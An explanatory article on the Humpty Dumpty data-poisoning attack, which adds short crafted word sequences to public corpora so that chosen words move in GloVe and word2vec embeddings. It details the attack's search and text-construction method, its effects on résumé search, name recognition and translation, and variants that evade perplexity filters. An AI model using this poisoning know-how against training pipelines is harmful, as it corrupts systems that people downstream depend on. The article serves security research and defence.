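# The Humpty Dumpty attack: changing what words mean to a machine by poisoning its training text

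## Word embeddings and an attacker who can add to their training text

The Humpty Dumpty attack changes what a word means to a computer program by adding text to the collection from which the program learns word meanings. Roei Schuster, Tal Schuster, Yoav Meri and Vitaly Shmatikov described it in *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), a paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attack targets word embeddings, which are tables that give each word a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar ways get similar lists. They showed that someone who adds a few hundred short word sequences to a large public body of text can control which words get similar lists. This also affects search, name recognition and translation software that relies on the table. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker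 wants.

The title comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, which the paper quotes at the start. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that when he uses a word, "it means just what I choose it to mean", and Alice doubts that anyone can make words mean so many different things. Roei Schuster and Shmatikov later wrote another poisoning paper, *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), about tools that complete programmers' code. Their co-authors on that paper, Congzheng Song and Eran Tromer, had no part in the work on word embeddings.

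### Words as vectors

An embedding gives every word in its vocabulary a vector, usually a list of 50 to 300 numbers. The individual numbers have no meaning that anyone can readily read off. The information lies in the direction of the vector, and the usual measure of how similar two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, or cosine similarity. For vectors y and z it is

cos(y, z) = (y · z) / (‖y‖ ‖z‖)

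where y · z is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖y‖ is the length of y. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they stand at a right angle. Schuster and colleagues misprint the formula in their background section but have it right in an appendix.

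The training program learns what words mean only from a corpus, the collection of text on which someone trains a model. In effect, it extracts a set of counts from the corpus. The co-occurrence count of two words records how often they appear near each other, within perhaps ten words on either side, with closer appearances weighted more. In GloVe, one of the embedding methods that the attack targets, two adjacent words add 1 to their count, words two places apart add 1/2, and words three places apart add 1/3. Embedding methods rely on the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, which Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, trace to the linguist Zellig Harris.

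A word's vector changes when the training text changes, even without an attacker. In *DHPLT*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) trained separate embeddings on web pages from three periods and looked up the nearest neighbours of "AI". In pages from 2011 to 2015, the neighbours almost all referred to characters in video games. By 2020 and 2021 they included chatbots, machine learning, robots and unmanned vehicles, and in the newest pages they were ChatGPT and generative AI. This shift came from a great many people writing ordinary text. The Humpty Dumpty attack deliberately produces the same kind of shift, for a word the attacker chooses and with far less text.

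Training an embedding can take billions of words of text, so most people who build an application would rather start from a finished embedding. Any application built this way is a downstream task. For example, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, replaced the default vectors in Stanza, Stanford's language-processing toolkit, with their own, then trained the toolkit to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. They left the vectors unchanged during that training. This reuse also makes embeddings attractive to an attacker, since one corrupted embedding can reach every application that loads it, including ones the attacker has never heard of.

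Fixed word vectors are no longer the leading technology. Language models such as BERT and GPT compute a different vector for a word depending on the sentence around it, and Fedorova and colleagues date the end of fixed vectors' dominance in research on how word meanings change to around 2021 or 2022. But people still train and use fixed vectors, mostly because they are simple and need little computing power. Carlson and colleagues retrained GloVe on newer text partly because the 2014 release has no vector for "covid", and the embeddings in *DHPLT* cover 41 languages. Researchers also still use older sets of vectors. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses ready-made GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, and *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses Stanford's original GloVe release because it gives each word the same vector in every context.

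### How GloVe and word2vec produce the vectors

Schuster and colleagues attacked GloVe and two models from the word2vec family. GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues introduced in 2014, learns two vectors for each word u: a word vector w(u), for u as the word under consideration, and a context vector c(u), for u as somebody else's neighbour. Writing C(u,v) for the co-occurrence count of u and v, GloVe looks for the vectors that make this sum as small as possible, over all pairs with a count above zero:

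Σ f(C(u,v)) · (w(u)·c(v) + b(u) + b′(v) − log C(u,v))²

The dot product of one word's word vector and another's context vector should match the logarithm of their count, after a correction for each word. The corrections b(u) and b′(v), called biases, are single numbers that training adjusts along with the vectors. They account for common words having high counts with nearly every other word. The function f limits the influence of rare pairs. In Carlson and colleagues' settings, a pair with a count of 100 or more gets full weight and a pair with a count of 10 gets a weight of about 0.18. When training ends, GloVe adds each word's two vectors, so the embedding of u is w(u) + c(u).

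Word2vec builds no table of counts and passes through the text itself. In the skip-gram model, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, extended, the task is to predict a word's neighbours from the word. Doing this exactly would mean comparing every candidate in the vocabulary at every step, so they proposed a shortcut, negative sampling. For each true pair (u, v) the program draws k other words at random and adjusts the vectors to increase

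log σ(w(u)·c(v)) + Σ log σ(−w(u)·c(n))

where the sum runs over the k random words n, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into something between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a high dot product for words that really did appear together, and the second penalises a high dot product for random partners. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small training sets and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. This model is skip-gram with negative sampling, or SGNS.

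The other word2vec model is the continuous bag-of-words model with hierarchical softmax, or CBHS. It predicts in the opposite direction, from the neighbours to the word in the middle, and uses hierarchical softmax to avoid the full comparison. Hierarchical softmax places the whole vocabulary at the tips of a branching tree, so that predicting a word becomes a series of left-or-right choices, about 20 on average for the 692,000-word vocabulary that Mikolov and colleagues used. Each fork has its own vector, and these vectors replace the second set of word vectors. Both word2vec models keep only the word vectors w(u) as the embedding.

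### The matrices behind the vectors

An attacker wants to predict the effect of added text without training a new embedding for every attempt. Levy and Goldberg supplied much of the theory that makes this possible by working out the values that dot products in SGNS converge to when each can vary independently of the others.

Take one pair of words and write x for the dot product w(u)·c(v). Every real appearance of the pair pushes x up, and every time v turns up as a random partner for u, x comes down. The two forces balance when e^x equals the number of times the pair occurs, divided by k times the number of times that chance alone would produce it. Taking logarithms,

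w(u)·c(v) = PMI(u,v) − log k, where PMI(u,v) = log( P(u,v) / (P(u) P(v)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is an older measure of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. Suppose a corpus yields a million word pairs, with "polar" in 1,000 of them and "bear" in 2,000. By chance, the two would occur together twice. If they actually occur together 200 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6 (in natural logarithms), which with k = 5 gives a shifted value of 3.0. Suppose "the" is in 50,000 pairs and occurs with "polar" 60 times, against 50 by chance. The PMI is only 0.18, which falls below zero after the shift, because occurring with "the" gives the model almost no information about "polar".

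SGNS in effect compresses these values into short vectors, as if they were in a grid with a row for every word and a column for every context, although it never builds the grid. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit matrix factorisation. Most pairs of words never occur together, so their entries in the grid would be minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed replacing every negative entry with 0, which gives the shifted positive PMI matrix, or SPPMI. This matrix only approximates the optimum of SGNS, although Schuster and colleagues present it as exact. The difference hardly matters, because on English Wikipedia with k = 5, SPPMI came within 0.00004% of the best possible value of the training objective.

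A larger gap comes from the result's assumption that vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its ideal value independently of the others. Real vectors are much too short for that. In the same test, SGNS vectors with 500 numbers each missed the best value by 36%. The matrix therefore describes the ideal solution very well but the vectors people actually use much more roughly, so any prediction made from counts alone needs checking against trained embeddings. The derivation covers SGNS and one close relative but not CBHS.

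GloVe has a matching matrix, and it follows directly from the objective above. Each squared term vanishes when w(u)·c(v) equals the log count minus the two biases, so the entries, again with negative values set to 0, are

max( log C(u,v) − b(u) − b′(v), 0 )

The biases have roughly the same effect as dividing by the words' frequencies in PMI. In both matrices, an attacker can compute how an entry will change when a count goes up, at least if the biases don't change. Schuster and colleagues based their formula for predicting similarity on this.

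### Two ways for words to be close

Words can be close in an embedding for two reasons. They have first-order proximity if they appear next to each other, as "polar" and "bear" do, and second-order proximity if they appear among the same other words, even if they never appear together. Synonyms tend to have second-order rather than first-order proximity, because a writer who has used one has little need for the other.

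Schuster and colleagues give the example of "horrible". In GloVe, "terrible" is among its three nearest neighbours, but "terrible" ranks only 3,675th among all words by direct association (PMI) with "horrible". An attacker who used direct association to judge similarity would therefore badly misjudge which words the embedding places together.

The two kinds of proximity enter GloVe and word2vec differently. Because GloVe adds word and context vectors, the dot product of two finished embeddings splits into four parts:

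(w(u) + c(u)) · (w(v) + c(v)) = w(u)·w(v) + c(u)·c(v) + w(u)·c(v) + c(u)·w(v)

Training fits the last two parts to the co-occurrence count of u and v, so they express first-order proximity. The first two compare the words by the contexts they appear in, which is second-order proximity. Word2vec discards the context vectors, which leaves only w(u)·w(v). Writing two words side by side should therefore raise their similarity more in GloVe than in SGNS, where an attacker has to give the two words the same neighbours. The second-order claim is less well supported than the first-order one. Levy and Goldberg know of no formal proof that SGNS maximises the dot product of similar words, although in practice similar words do end up with similar vectors.

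### What the attacker can do

The attacker in *Humpty Dumpty* can only add sequences of at most 11 words to a public corpus such as Wikipedia or Twitter. Someone else then trains an embedding on that corpus in the normal way, and a third party may build an application on the embedding. The attacker does not change the training code, the application or the application's inputs, such as search queries. An appendix covers an attacker who can also delete text. The attacker may want to make one word a top-ranked neighbour of another, or to move a word from one group of related words to another. The word can be an existing one or one the attacker has made up.

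How realistic this attack is depends on how much of the training text outsiders can add to, which varies between the two newer sets of GloVe vectors. Carlson and colleagues trained one set on Wikipedia and two copies of Gigaword, a collection of newswire stories from 1994 to 2010. Nobody can now add to Gigaword, which makes up about 74% of that text, but the rest is from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. The Wikipedia text came from a single dump dated 20 July 2024, so an edit would have affected the vectors only if it was still in place then. The other set looks more exposed, because 68.9 billion of its roughly 220 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) are from Reddit, where anyone can post, and most of the rest are from general web pages. An invented word faces a small extra hurdle in the Wikipedia and Gigaword set, whose vocabulary leaves out words that appear fewer than 20 times.

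Schuster and colleagues mention fastText, another popular embedding, but did not attack it, and its different design could matter. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) started from skip-gram but built each word's vector as the sum of one vector for the word itself and one for every run of three to six letters within it. The runs in "where" include "whe", "her" and "ere", and other words that contain one of these runs use the same vector for it. On one German test of word similarity, the correlation with human judgements was 61 (out of 100) for ordinary skip-gram and 70 for fastText. Part of the gain came from words that were missing from the training text and got vectors from their spelling alone.

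FastText's use of spelling might help or hinder an attacker. Text about similarly spelled words could make a word's vector harder to move, and an invented word would already have a vector before it appeared in any text. But an attack on one word might also move the vectors of words spelled like it. Without an experiment on fastText, there is no good reason to assume that the results for GloVe and word2vec apply to it.

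## How the attack chooses and writes the text to insert

The attacker can add text to the training corpus and wants two word vectors to have a particular similarity after training. Text becomes vectors through co-occurrence counts and a training run that can take hours, so Schuster and colleagues work backwards from the similarity. They translate it into a target value for a formula that needs only the counts, search for the smallest increase in counts that reaches this value, and write short word sequences that produce the increase. The victim then trains an embedding on the enlarged corpus, and if the formula predicts the similarity well, the new embedding has the similarity the attacker wanted.

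### Predicting similarity from counts

Most earlier formulas linking counts to vectors set the dot product of two words' vectors roughly equal to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, minus a correction for each word. Some papers supported this with correlation tests. These formulas leave out second-order proximity, which is how much two words appear near the same other words, so they fail on pairs like "horrible" and "terrible".

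The attacker also needs a formula whose value, when deliberately changed, changes the embedding too. Correlation isn't enough to show this. Words that often appear together in ordinary text tend to have many other neighbours in common, so the number of times they appear together could correlate with their similarity even if only the common neighbours affected it. In that case, an attacker who increased only that number would not change the similarity.

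The formula that Schuster and colleagues arrived at averages a first-order and a second-order term:

sim(u,v) = ½ · M(u,v) / N(u,v) + ½ · cos(M(u), M(v))

M is the matrix behind the embedding, either GloVe's or the SPPMI matrix of SGNS. Its entries have the form

M(u,v) = max( log C(u,v) − B(u) − B(v), 0 )

where B(u) and B(v) are corrections for how common the words are (for GloVe, the biases). M(u) is the whole row for u. The divisor N(u,v) keeps the first term between 0 and 1. It is the geometric mean of two hypothetical entries: the one the pair would have if all of u's co-occurrences were with v, and the one it would have if all of v's were with u.

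The attack uses the second-order term because the part of GloVe's objective that concerns a word's own vector depends only on that word's row, so two words with identical rows should end up with nearly identical vectors. Equal weights suit GloVe, which adds word and context vectors, but for SGNS the second-order term works slightly better alone.

To test the formula on unmodified text, Schuster and colleagues picked 500 source and 500 target words at random from Wikipedia's 50,000 most frequent words and compared all 250,000 pairs. For GloVe, the combined formula correlated at 0.56 with the embedding's cosine similarity, compared with 0.47 for the first-order term alone and 0.53 for the second-order term alone. For SGNS, the best result was 0.47, from the second-order term with the SPPMI matrix.

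A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation in similarity, and 0.47 for about 22%, so the formula is a poor guide to how similar two arbitrary words are. The attack works much better than these correlations suggest, probably because it takes a single pair and pushes the formula's value far above where it started. Across the 100 pairs that Schuster and colleagues attacked in GloVe, similarity in the retrained embedding rose roughly in line with the formula.

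Later theory supports the link between counts and vectors. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaces word2vec's objective with a close approximation and solves for the final vectors using corpus statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies the names of the months, which form a circle in an embedding. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words vary with the time of year.

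*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar observation, that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen" even after someone removes pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the training data. Both results are good evidence that words can be related in an embedding without appearing together in the text, as the second-order term assumes. The exact solutions would be less convenient for an attacker than the formula, which needs only the rows of the words involved. They generally require decomposing a matrix with a row for every word in the vocabulary, and the attacker would have to repeat this for each candidate change.

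### Two objectives

A rank attack tries to make the source word one of the target word's r nearest neighbours, with as small a change set as possible. A proximity attack fixes the size of the change set and tries to move the source word as far as that allows. It can involve several target words at once, some to approach (the set POS) and some to move away from (NEG). The attacker maximises

J = ( Σ sim(s,t) over t in POS − Σ sim(s,t) over t in NEG ) / ( |POS| + |NEG| )

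where s is the source word. The size of a change set is the number of sequences in it or the most appearances it adds for any single word, whichever is larger. A change set of size 1,250 therefore has at most 1,250 sequences and 13,750 words.

The rank attack also needs a value of the formula to aim for. Finding the target's r-th neighbour by the formula would require comparing the target with the whole vocabulary. Schuster and colleagues instead take the target's neighbours ranked near r in an existing embedding, compute the formula between each one and the target, and use the highest value. They add a small safety margin because ranks in an embedding differ somewhat from one training run to the next. The margin requires some extra text but makes success more likely.

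### The greedy search

The search starts with no added counts. At each step, it considers increasing each vocabulary word's count with the source word by any multiple of 1/5 up to 6. It makes the one increase that improves the objective most per unit of added text, then repeats the process from the new counts. It stops when it reaches the wanted value or runs out of budget.

Take a target word whose row has the entries (3, 2, 1, 0) for "server", "cloud", "deploy" and "football". The source word is a made-up string with an empty row. Adding text can change its row as follows:

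| Source word's row | Cosine with the target's row | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The last row has a perfect second-order score even though the two words never appear together. Most of the gain comes from the first association, and each later one contributes less, so the attacker can also stop early and write the two words side by side. For example, stopping at (3, 2, 0, 0) and adding enough direct co-occurrences for a first-order term of 0.4 gives a combined score of (0.4 + 0.96)/2, or 0.68.

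An existing source word would be harder to move because it already has associations. If its entry for "football" were already 3, adding the other three entries would give (3, 2, 1, 3), with a cosine of only 0.78.

The entries are logarithms, so the count needed grows exponentially with the size of the entry. Suppose the two corrections B(u) and B(v) sum to 1.5 for each of the three useful words. Entries of 1, 2 and 3 then need counts of about 12, 33 and 90. But the cosine depends only on a row's direction, so the row (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0) would also have a cosine of 1, with counts of about 20, 12 and 7. According to the formula, the attacker can get the right mix of neighbours without matching the target's counts.

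Gradient methods, the usual way to optimise a function like this, mostly fail here. They change each count slightly in whichever direction improves the objective. But with corrections that sum to 1.5, an entry stays at zero until the count passes e^1.5, or about 4.5. Raising the count from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 2, gains nothing, so the gradient is zero. A jump to 6 raises the entry to log 6 − 1.5, or about 0.29, and the greedy search can compare that gain with the amount of text it requires. Gradient methods also produce arbitrarily small changes, while real text can only change counts by certain fixed amounts.

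The limit of 6 also means that if a word has never appeared near the source word, and the two words' corrections sum to more than about 1.8 (log 6), no single step can raise its entry above zero. The search will tend to pass over very common words because they have large corrections.

Schuster and colleagues store the row lengths and dot products and update them after each step, because recomputing the objective from scratch for every option would be far too slow with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words. Each option then takes a small, fixed amount of work, and a graphics processor can evaluate many in parallel. For a change set of 1,250, the search took 3.5 minutes on average.

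They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a greedy proximity attack that uses only the second-order term reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible objective value. The main assumption is submodularity, which means that earlier additions never increase the gain from a later one. They say this is "not true in practice". It can fail at the 4.5 threshold, for example, where the first few units of count gain nothing and a later one does. The proof also fixes every step at 1/5, which rules out the jumps that make the search work. The 63% therefore isn't guaranteed for the real attack, but a greedy method is still a sensible choice because gains nearly always shrank over the first 10,000 steps of actual runs.

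### Turning counts into text

The search produces a list of words and how much each word's co-occurrence count with the source word should rise. The attack uses two kinds of sequence to create these increases.

For first-order proximity, the attacker writes a sequence containing only the source word and the target word, side by side. Each copy adds 1 to the pair's count, so an increase of 40 takes 40 identical copies. Alternating the two words several times in one sequence would raise the count two or three times as much for each added appearance. Schuster and colleagues decided against this because a simple filter could then remove all of the attacker's first-order sequences and almost nothing else. Only 0.03% of the tweets in their corpus had two words alternating in this way.

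For second-order proximity, the source word goes in the middle of an 11-word sequence, with five words from the list on each side. The placement program puts each word in turn into the free slots whose weights best fit the required increase. With GloVe's weights, a word that requires an increase of 1.5 could go right beside the source word in one sequence (adding 1) and two places away in another (adding 1/2). The program then fills any leftover slots with random words from the list.

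A full sequence of this kind adds about 4.6 to the source word's counts, while a two-word sequence adds only 1. Adding one unit of first-order count therefore takes more than four times as many sequences as adding one unit of second-order count, and the search accounts for this when comparing possible steps.

As a side effect, the words placed around the source word also become neighbours of one another. This has little effect because the program adds most of them only a few times. For the benchmark's change sets, the total co-occurrence count changed by less than 1% for 99% of these words. The formula's values after placement also had a correlation above 0.99 with the values predicted during the search. The resulting text is an ungrammatical string of words, although Schuster and colleagues also wrote more natural variants to get past a filter.

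### Results on Wikipedia

For their main benchmark, Schuster and colleagues used a full dump of Wikipedia from January 2018. They drew 100 random pairs of source and target words from the 100,000 most common words, ran a proximity attack on each, added all the sequences to the corpus and trained new embeddings. The vocabulary had 400,000 words, so before the attack a typical source word ranked about halfway down its target's list of neighbours.

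| Embedding | Size of change set | Median rank before | Median rank after | Average rise in cosine | Pairs in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 0.64 | 72 |
| SGNS | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 0.50 | 35 |
| SGNS | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 0.56 | 49 |
| CBHS | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 0.45 | 25 |
| CBHS | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 0.55 | 35 |

The attack is strongest against GloVe. It still moves words very far in the word2vec models, but at the smaller size most source words do not reach the top ten. It works even on CBHS, which nobody had shown to factorise a matrix of counts. The word2vec results might understate what an attacker could do. Schuster and colleagues shuffled their sequences into the corpus, although they had found the attack on word2vec much more effective with the sequences at the end of the file.

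The benchmark also tests the formula more directly than the correlations did. An attack using only the first-order term reached a median rank of 3 against GloVe, so writing two words side by side is nearly enough for that model. The same approach reached only 1,079 against SGNS, which is consistent with SGNS discarding its context vectors.

More surprisingly, the formula for SGNS that correlated less with similarity gave a much stronger attack. The second-order term had a correlation of 0.47 with similarity when it used the SPPMI matrix and 0.29 when it used GloVe's matrix. But the attack based on GloVe's matrix reached a median rank of 37, while the one based on SPPMI reached 226. The paper does not explain this result.

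### Attackers who know less, or can delete text

An attacker may not have the victim's whole corpus or know how the victim will train the embedding. Schuster and colleagues gave one attacker a random 10% of Wikipedia's articles. This attacker ran the search with a tenth of the budget, multiplied the counts by ten and wrote the sequences for the full corpus. Against GloVe, the median rank was again 2, with 79 source words in the top ten. When the attacker also assumed settings different from the victim's, including vectors half as long and a wider window, the median rank was still 2, with 75 source words in the top ten.

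Planning with the wrong algorithm weakened the attack much more. An attack on GloVe planned with SGNS reached a median rank of 110, with 11 source words in the top ten, and an attack on SGNS planned with GloVe reached a median rank of 152, with 19 in the top ten. Schuster and colleagues call these effects dramatic, which is fair because the ranks started near 190,000. But an application that uses only a word's few nearest neighbours would usually not be affected.

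In another test, the victim trained GloVe on a mixture of Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, while the attacker had only Wikipedia. The median rank was 2, and 68 source words reached the top ten. In all these tests the attacker's text came from a source the victim also used, so the results show that a sample is enough but leave open whether an attacker could plan with entirely different text.

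Schuster and colleagues found that letting the attacker delete text as well as add it made almost no difference to the formula's value, which was the only thing they measured. This is surprising because deletion seems likely to help, especially with an existing word that has unwanted associations, like "football" in the example above. They tested three pairs from George Orwell's slogans in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: war and peace, freedom and slavery, ignorance and strength. The attacker could replace words near the source word with random ones, which counted the same as adding text. For war and peace, the value was 0.219 with or without deletions. For ignorance and strength, it was 0.267 with additions alone and 0.264 with both.

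The paper describes this as a slight advantage for the attacker who can delete, but its figures show a slight disadvantage. That attacker could always choose not to delete, so the lower score must come from the greedy search making a worse choice. Three pairs are too few to show that deletion never helps, but they give no evidence that an attacker who can only add text, as on Twitter, is much worse off than one who can also edit what others have written, as on Wikipedia.

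## Effects on three applications and the defences tested

Moving a word in an embedding does harm only if it changes how some program behaves. Schuster and colleagues tested for such changes in three applications: searching résumés, picking out names in tweets, and translating word by word.

### Résumé search

A search program that looks only for the exact words of a query will miss résumés that describe the same skill differently. Query expansion addresses this by adding each query word's K nearest neighbours in an embedding to the query. An attacker can exploit it by making up a word, putting it in their own résumé, and using a rank attack to make it the nearest neighbour of a word that recruiters search for, such as "iOS". Every search for "iOS" then also looks for the made-up word, which only the attacker's résumé contains. Search engines commonly give rare words extra weight, so this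 single match can add a lot to the résumé's score.

Schuster and colleagues tried this with about 2,000 résumés, 700 queries and 18 target words. They first measured how often the made-up word came close enough to its target in an embedding of Wikipedia. The figures in brackets are average change-set sizes for only the targets where the attack succeeded.

| Embedding | Safety margin | Nearest neighbour | Among the five nearest |
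|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.1 | 61% (211) | 94% (341) |
| GloVe | 0.2 | 94% (661) | 100% (649) |
| SGNS | 0.2 | 39% (215) | 61% (287) |

In GloVe, doubling the safety margin raised the number of successes from 11 to 17 of the 18 targets, but each success needed about three times as much text. Schuster and colleagues describe the success rates for SGNS as high too, which seems generous because the made-up word became the nearest neighbour of only 7 targets.

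Once the word was in place, the attacker's résumé moved up sharply. With one neighbour added per query word, its median rank went from 88 to 1 when the query was only the target word, and from 103 to 6 when the query contained other words. With five neighbours added, the résumé ended up lower, going from 107 to 10 and from 111 to 14. A rank of 14 is on the second page if the program shows ten results per page. The extra neighbours probably dilute the advantage because they are mostly real words that other people's résumés also contain.

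A much simpler approach is for a job seeker to fill the résumé with real words that the program is likely to add to the query. In an appendix, Schuster and colleagues compared this approach with poisoning the embedding, and poisoning worked better.

### Company names in tweets

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and labelling them as people, places, companies and so on. Word vectors are especially useful for names that a program never saw in its own training examples, because a new company's name often has a vector close to those of companies the program did see. An attacker can therefore hide a company by moving its name's vector towards those of place names, or make an unknown name look like a company by moving its vector towards those of company names.

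The victim in this experiment trained GloVe on about 45 million English tweets from October 2018, then used a public set of labelled social media posts to train two recognition programs. One program used only the word vectors, while the other also used the letters of each word and a second kind of vector that depends on the surrounding text. The test used about 65 one-word company names that were not labelled as companies in the training examples.

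Neither program was very good even without an attack. The fuller program scored 42 out of 100 and the simpler one 32 on F1, which combines the share of names a program finds with the share of its answers that are right. The fuller program also recognised only 12 of the test names as companies.

To hide a name, the attacker moved it towards the five most common places in the training examples and away from the five companies nearest to it. The limit on added text depended on how often the name already appeared in the tweets, but never exceeded 2,500 for the first two attacks and 5,000 for the largest.

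| Limit, as a share of the name's existing appearances | Fuller program: companies / places | Vectors only: companies / places |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
| 1/40 | 12 / 4 | 4 / 5 |
| 1/4 | 10 / 10 | 1 / 8 |
| 1/2 | 6 / 19 | 1 / 22 |

The smallest attack had no effect on the fuller program. The largest halved the number of names it labelled as companies, a drop of 6, and raised the number it labelled as places from 4 to 19. The attack therefore added more wrong labels than it removed right ones, probably because many of the new place labels went to names that the program had already failed to recognise as companies. The letters and surrounding text gave the fuller program some protection, but not enough against the larger attacks.

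To promote a name, Schuster and colleagues invented the word "evilcorporation" and moved it towards the five most common companies in the training examples. (The paper's main text gives place names here, but its table of experimental settings lists companies, which fits the aim.) The fuller program also reads letters and might be influenced by "corporation", so they gave the invented word's vector to the real company names instead of testing the word itself. With the vector for unknown words, the fuller program recognised 7 of these names as companies. With the "evilcorporation" vector, it recognised 13 after an attack of size 250 and 25 after one of size 2,500. The program that used only vectors went from 0 to 8 and then 18.

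The 25 is also about twice the 12 names that the fuller program recognised from their own, unpoisoned vectors. But the test isolates the effect of the vector and doesn't show how the program would treat real tweets about a company called "evilcorporation".

Overall accuracy hardly changed. F1 scores moved by less than 0.01 for the fuller program and less than 0.03 for the simpler one, sometimes upwards, which Schuster and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. The standard accuracy test alone would therefore not reveal the poisoning.

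### Word translation

Embeddings of different languages tend to arrange their words in similar ways. The Spanish word "gato" has roughly the same relations to "pez" and "comer" as "cat" has to "fish" and "eat". A program can therefore use a list of known translations to learn a matrix W that lines up the English vectors with the Spanish ones. To translate an English word with vector x, it finds the Spanish word whose vector is nearest to Wx.

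An attacker can control the translation of an English word without altering the Spanish text or the matrix W. The program can require W to be orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing the angles between them. If a made-up word has a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" in the English embedding, that cosine stays the same after W is applied to both, so the made-up word will probably be near "gato". Another Spanish word could still be closer, because a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees.

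Schuster and colleagues tested this with GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and ready-made embeddings for Spanish, German and Italian. They aligned the embeddings with a toolkit called MUSE, which learned the matrix from 5,000 known word pairs. For each of 50 English target words, the attacker tried to give an invented word the same translation as the target. The last two columns count only the targets that the program translated correctly.

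| Language | Targets translated correctly, first answer | Attack success, first answer | Attack success, first ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% | 85% |
| German | 76% | 51% | 64% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% | 78% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the attack's success rate over all the targets, which is about 59% for Spanish, 39% for German and 40% for Italian. Schuster and colleagues conclude that a better translation model leads to more successful attacks. The Spanish result fits this, but the attack did no better on the German model than on the Italian one, even though the German model was better. The experiments used dictionaries of single words, so they provide little evidence about systems that translate whole sentences.

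### Watching word frequencies

Schuster and colleagues first consider defending against the attack by watching for words that suddenly become more common. They argue that this defence would fail, but they did not build a detector to test that claim.

According to the paper, a new word's sudden arrival isn't suspicious in itself, because new words appear on Twitter all the time and can spread very quickly, as "covfefe" did. The frequencies of common words are steadier, but the attack barely changes them. Sequences that give the source word new neighbours add only a few appearances of each neighbour. Sequences that put the source and target side by side repeat the target, but they raised a target's original count by at most 13% in the résumé attack and 3% in the translation attack, and by much less on average.

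This argument is convincing for the target words but less so for the source words. The largest attack on company names could increase a name's appearances by half, which a monitor might well notice, especially if the attacker posted everything at once. The point about new words also applies better to Twitter than to Wikipedia, which was the corpus for the résumé and translation attacks. A previously unused string that suddenly appeared several hundred times in an encyclopaedia would probably stand out more.

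A defender could also count pairs of adjacent words, since the attack may repeat the source and target side by side many times. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the attacker can leave out those pairs and still succeed by giving the two words the same neighbours.

### Filtering out unlikely text

The attack's sequences are ungrammatical, so a language model should find them unlikely. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n words it is

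perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(word i, given the words before it) )

where p is the probability that the language model assigns. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A defender can score every sentence this way and drop those above some threshold. This is still a standard way to clean training text, and *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) calls it a representative method among those that need no reference collection of good text.

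Schuster and colleagues filtered the Twitter corpus using scores from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The filter removed 80% of the attack text but also 20% of the real text, much of it presumably slang and fragments. In a corpus of 2 million sentences, it would discard 400,000 real ones to remove about 33 of the 41 sequences in an average attack.

They then tested a much harsher filter, which dropped the half of the text with the highest perplexity, on 2 million sentences from Twitter, with SGNS as the embedding. The attacker tried to make an invented word the nearest neighbour of each of 20 common words. Besides the plain attack, they tried three variants meant to look more natural. One builds its sequences from phrases already in the corpus. The other two pad the sequences with "and", and the strict version leaves less room for useful words next to the invented word. In the table, arrows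 point from results before filtering to results after it.

| Attack text | Average size of change set | Median rank | Words ranked under 10 | Real text lost when removing 80% of attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41 | 1 → mostly no vector | 95% → 25% | 20% |
| Existing phrases | 81 | 1 → 2 | 90% → 85% | 70% |
| "And", lenient | 52 | 1 → 670 | 90% → 30% | 50% |
| "And", strict | 99 | 2 → 56 | 70% → 40% | 66% |

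The filter stopped the plain attack for most words. More than half of the invented words appeared fewer than five times in the remaining text, too few for the embedding to include them. The variant with existing phrases needed about twice as much text, but the filter barely affected it, and a defender would have to discard 70% of the real corpus to remove most of the attack text. None of the variants requires the attacker to know which language model the defender uses.

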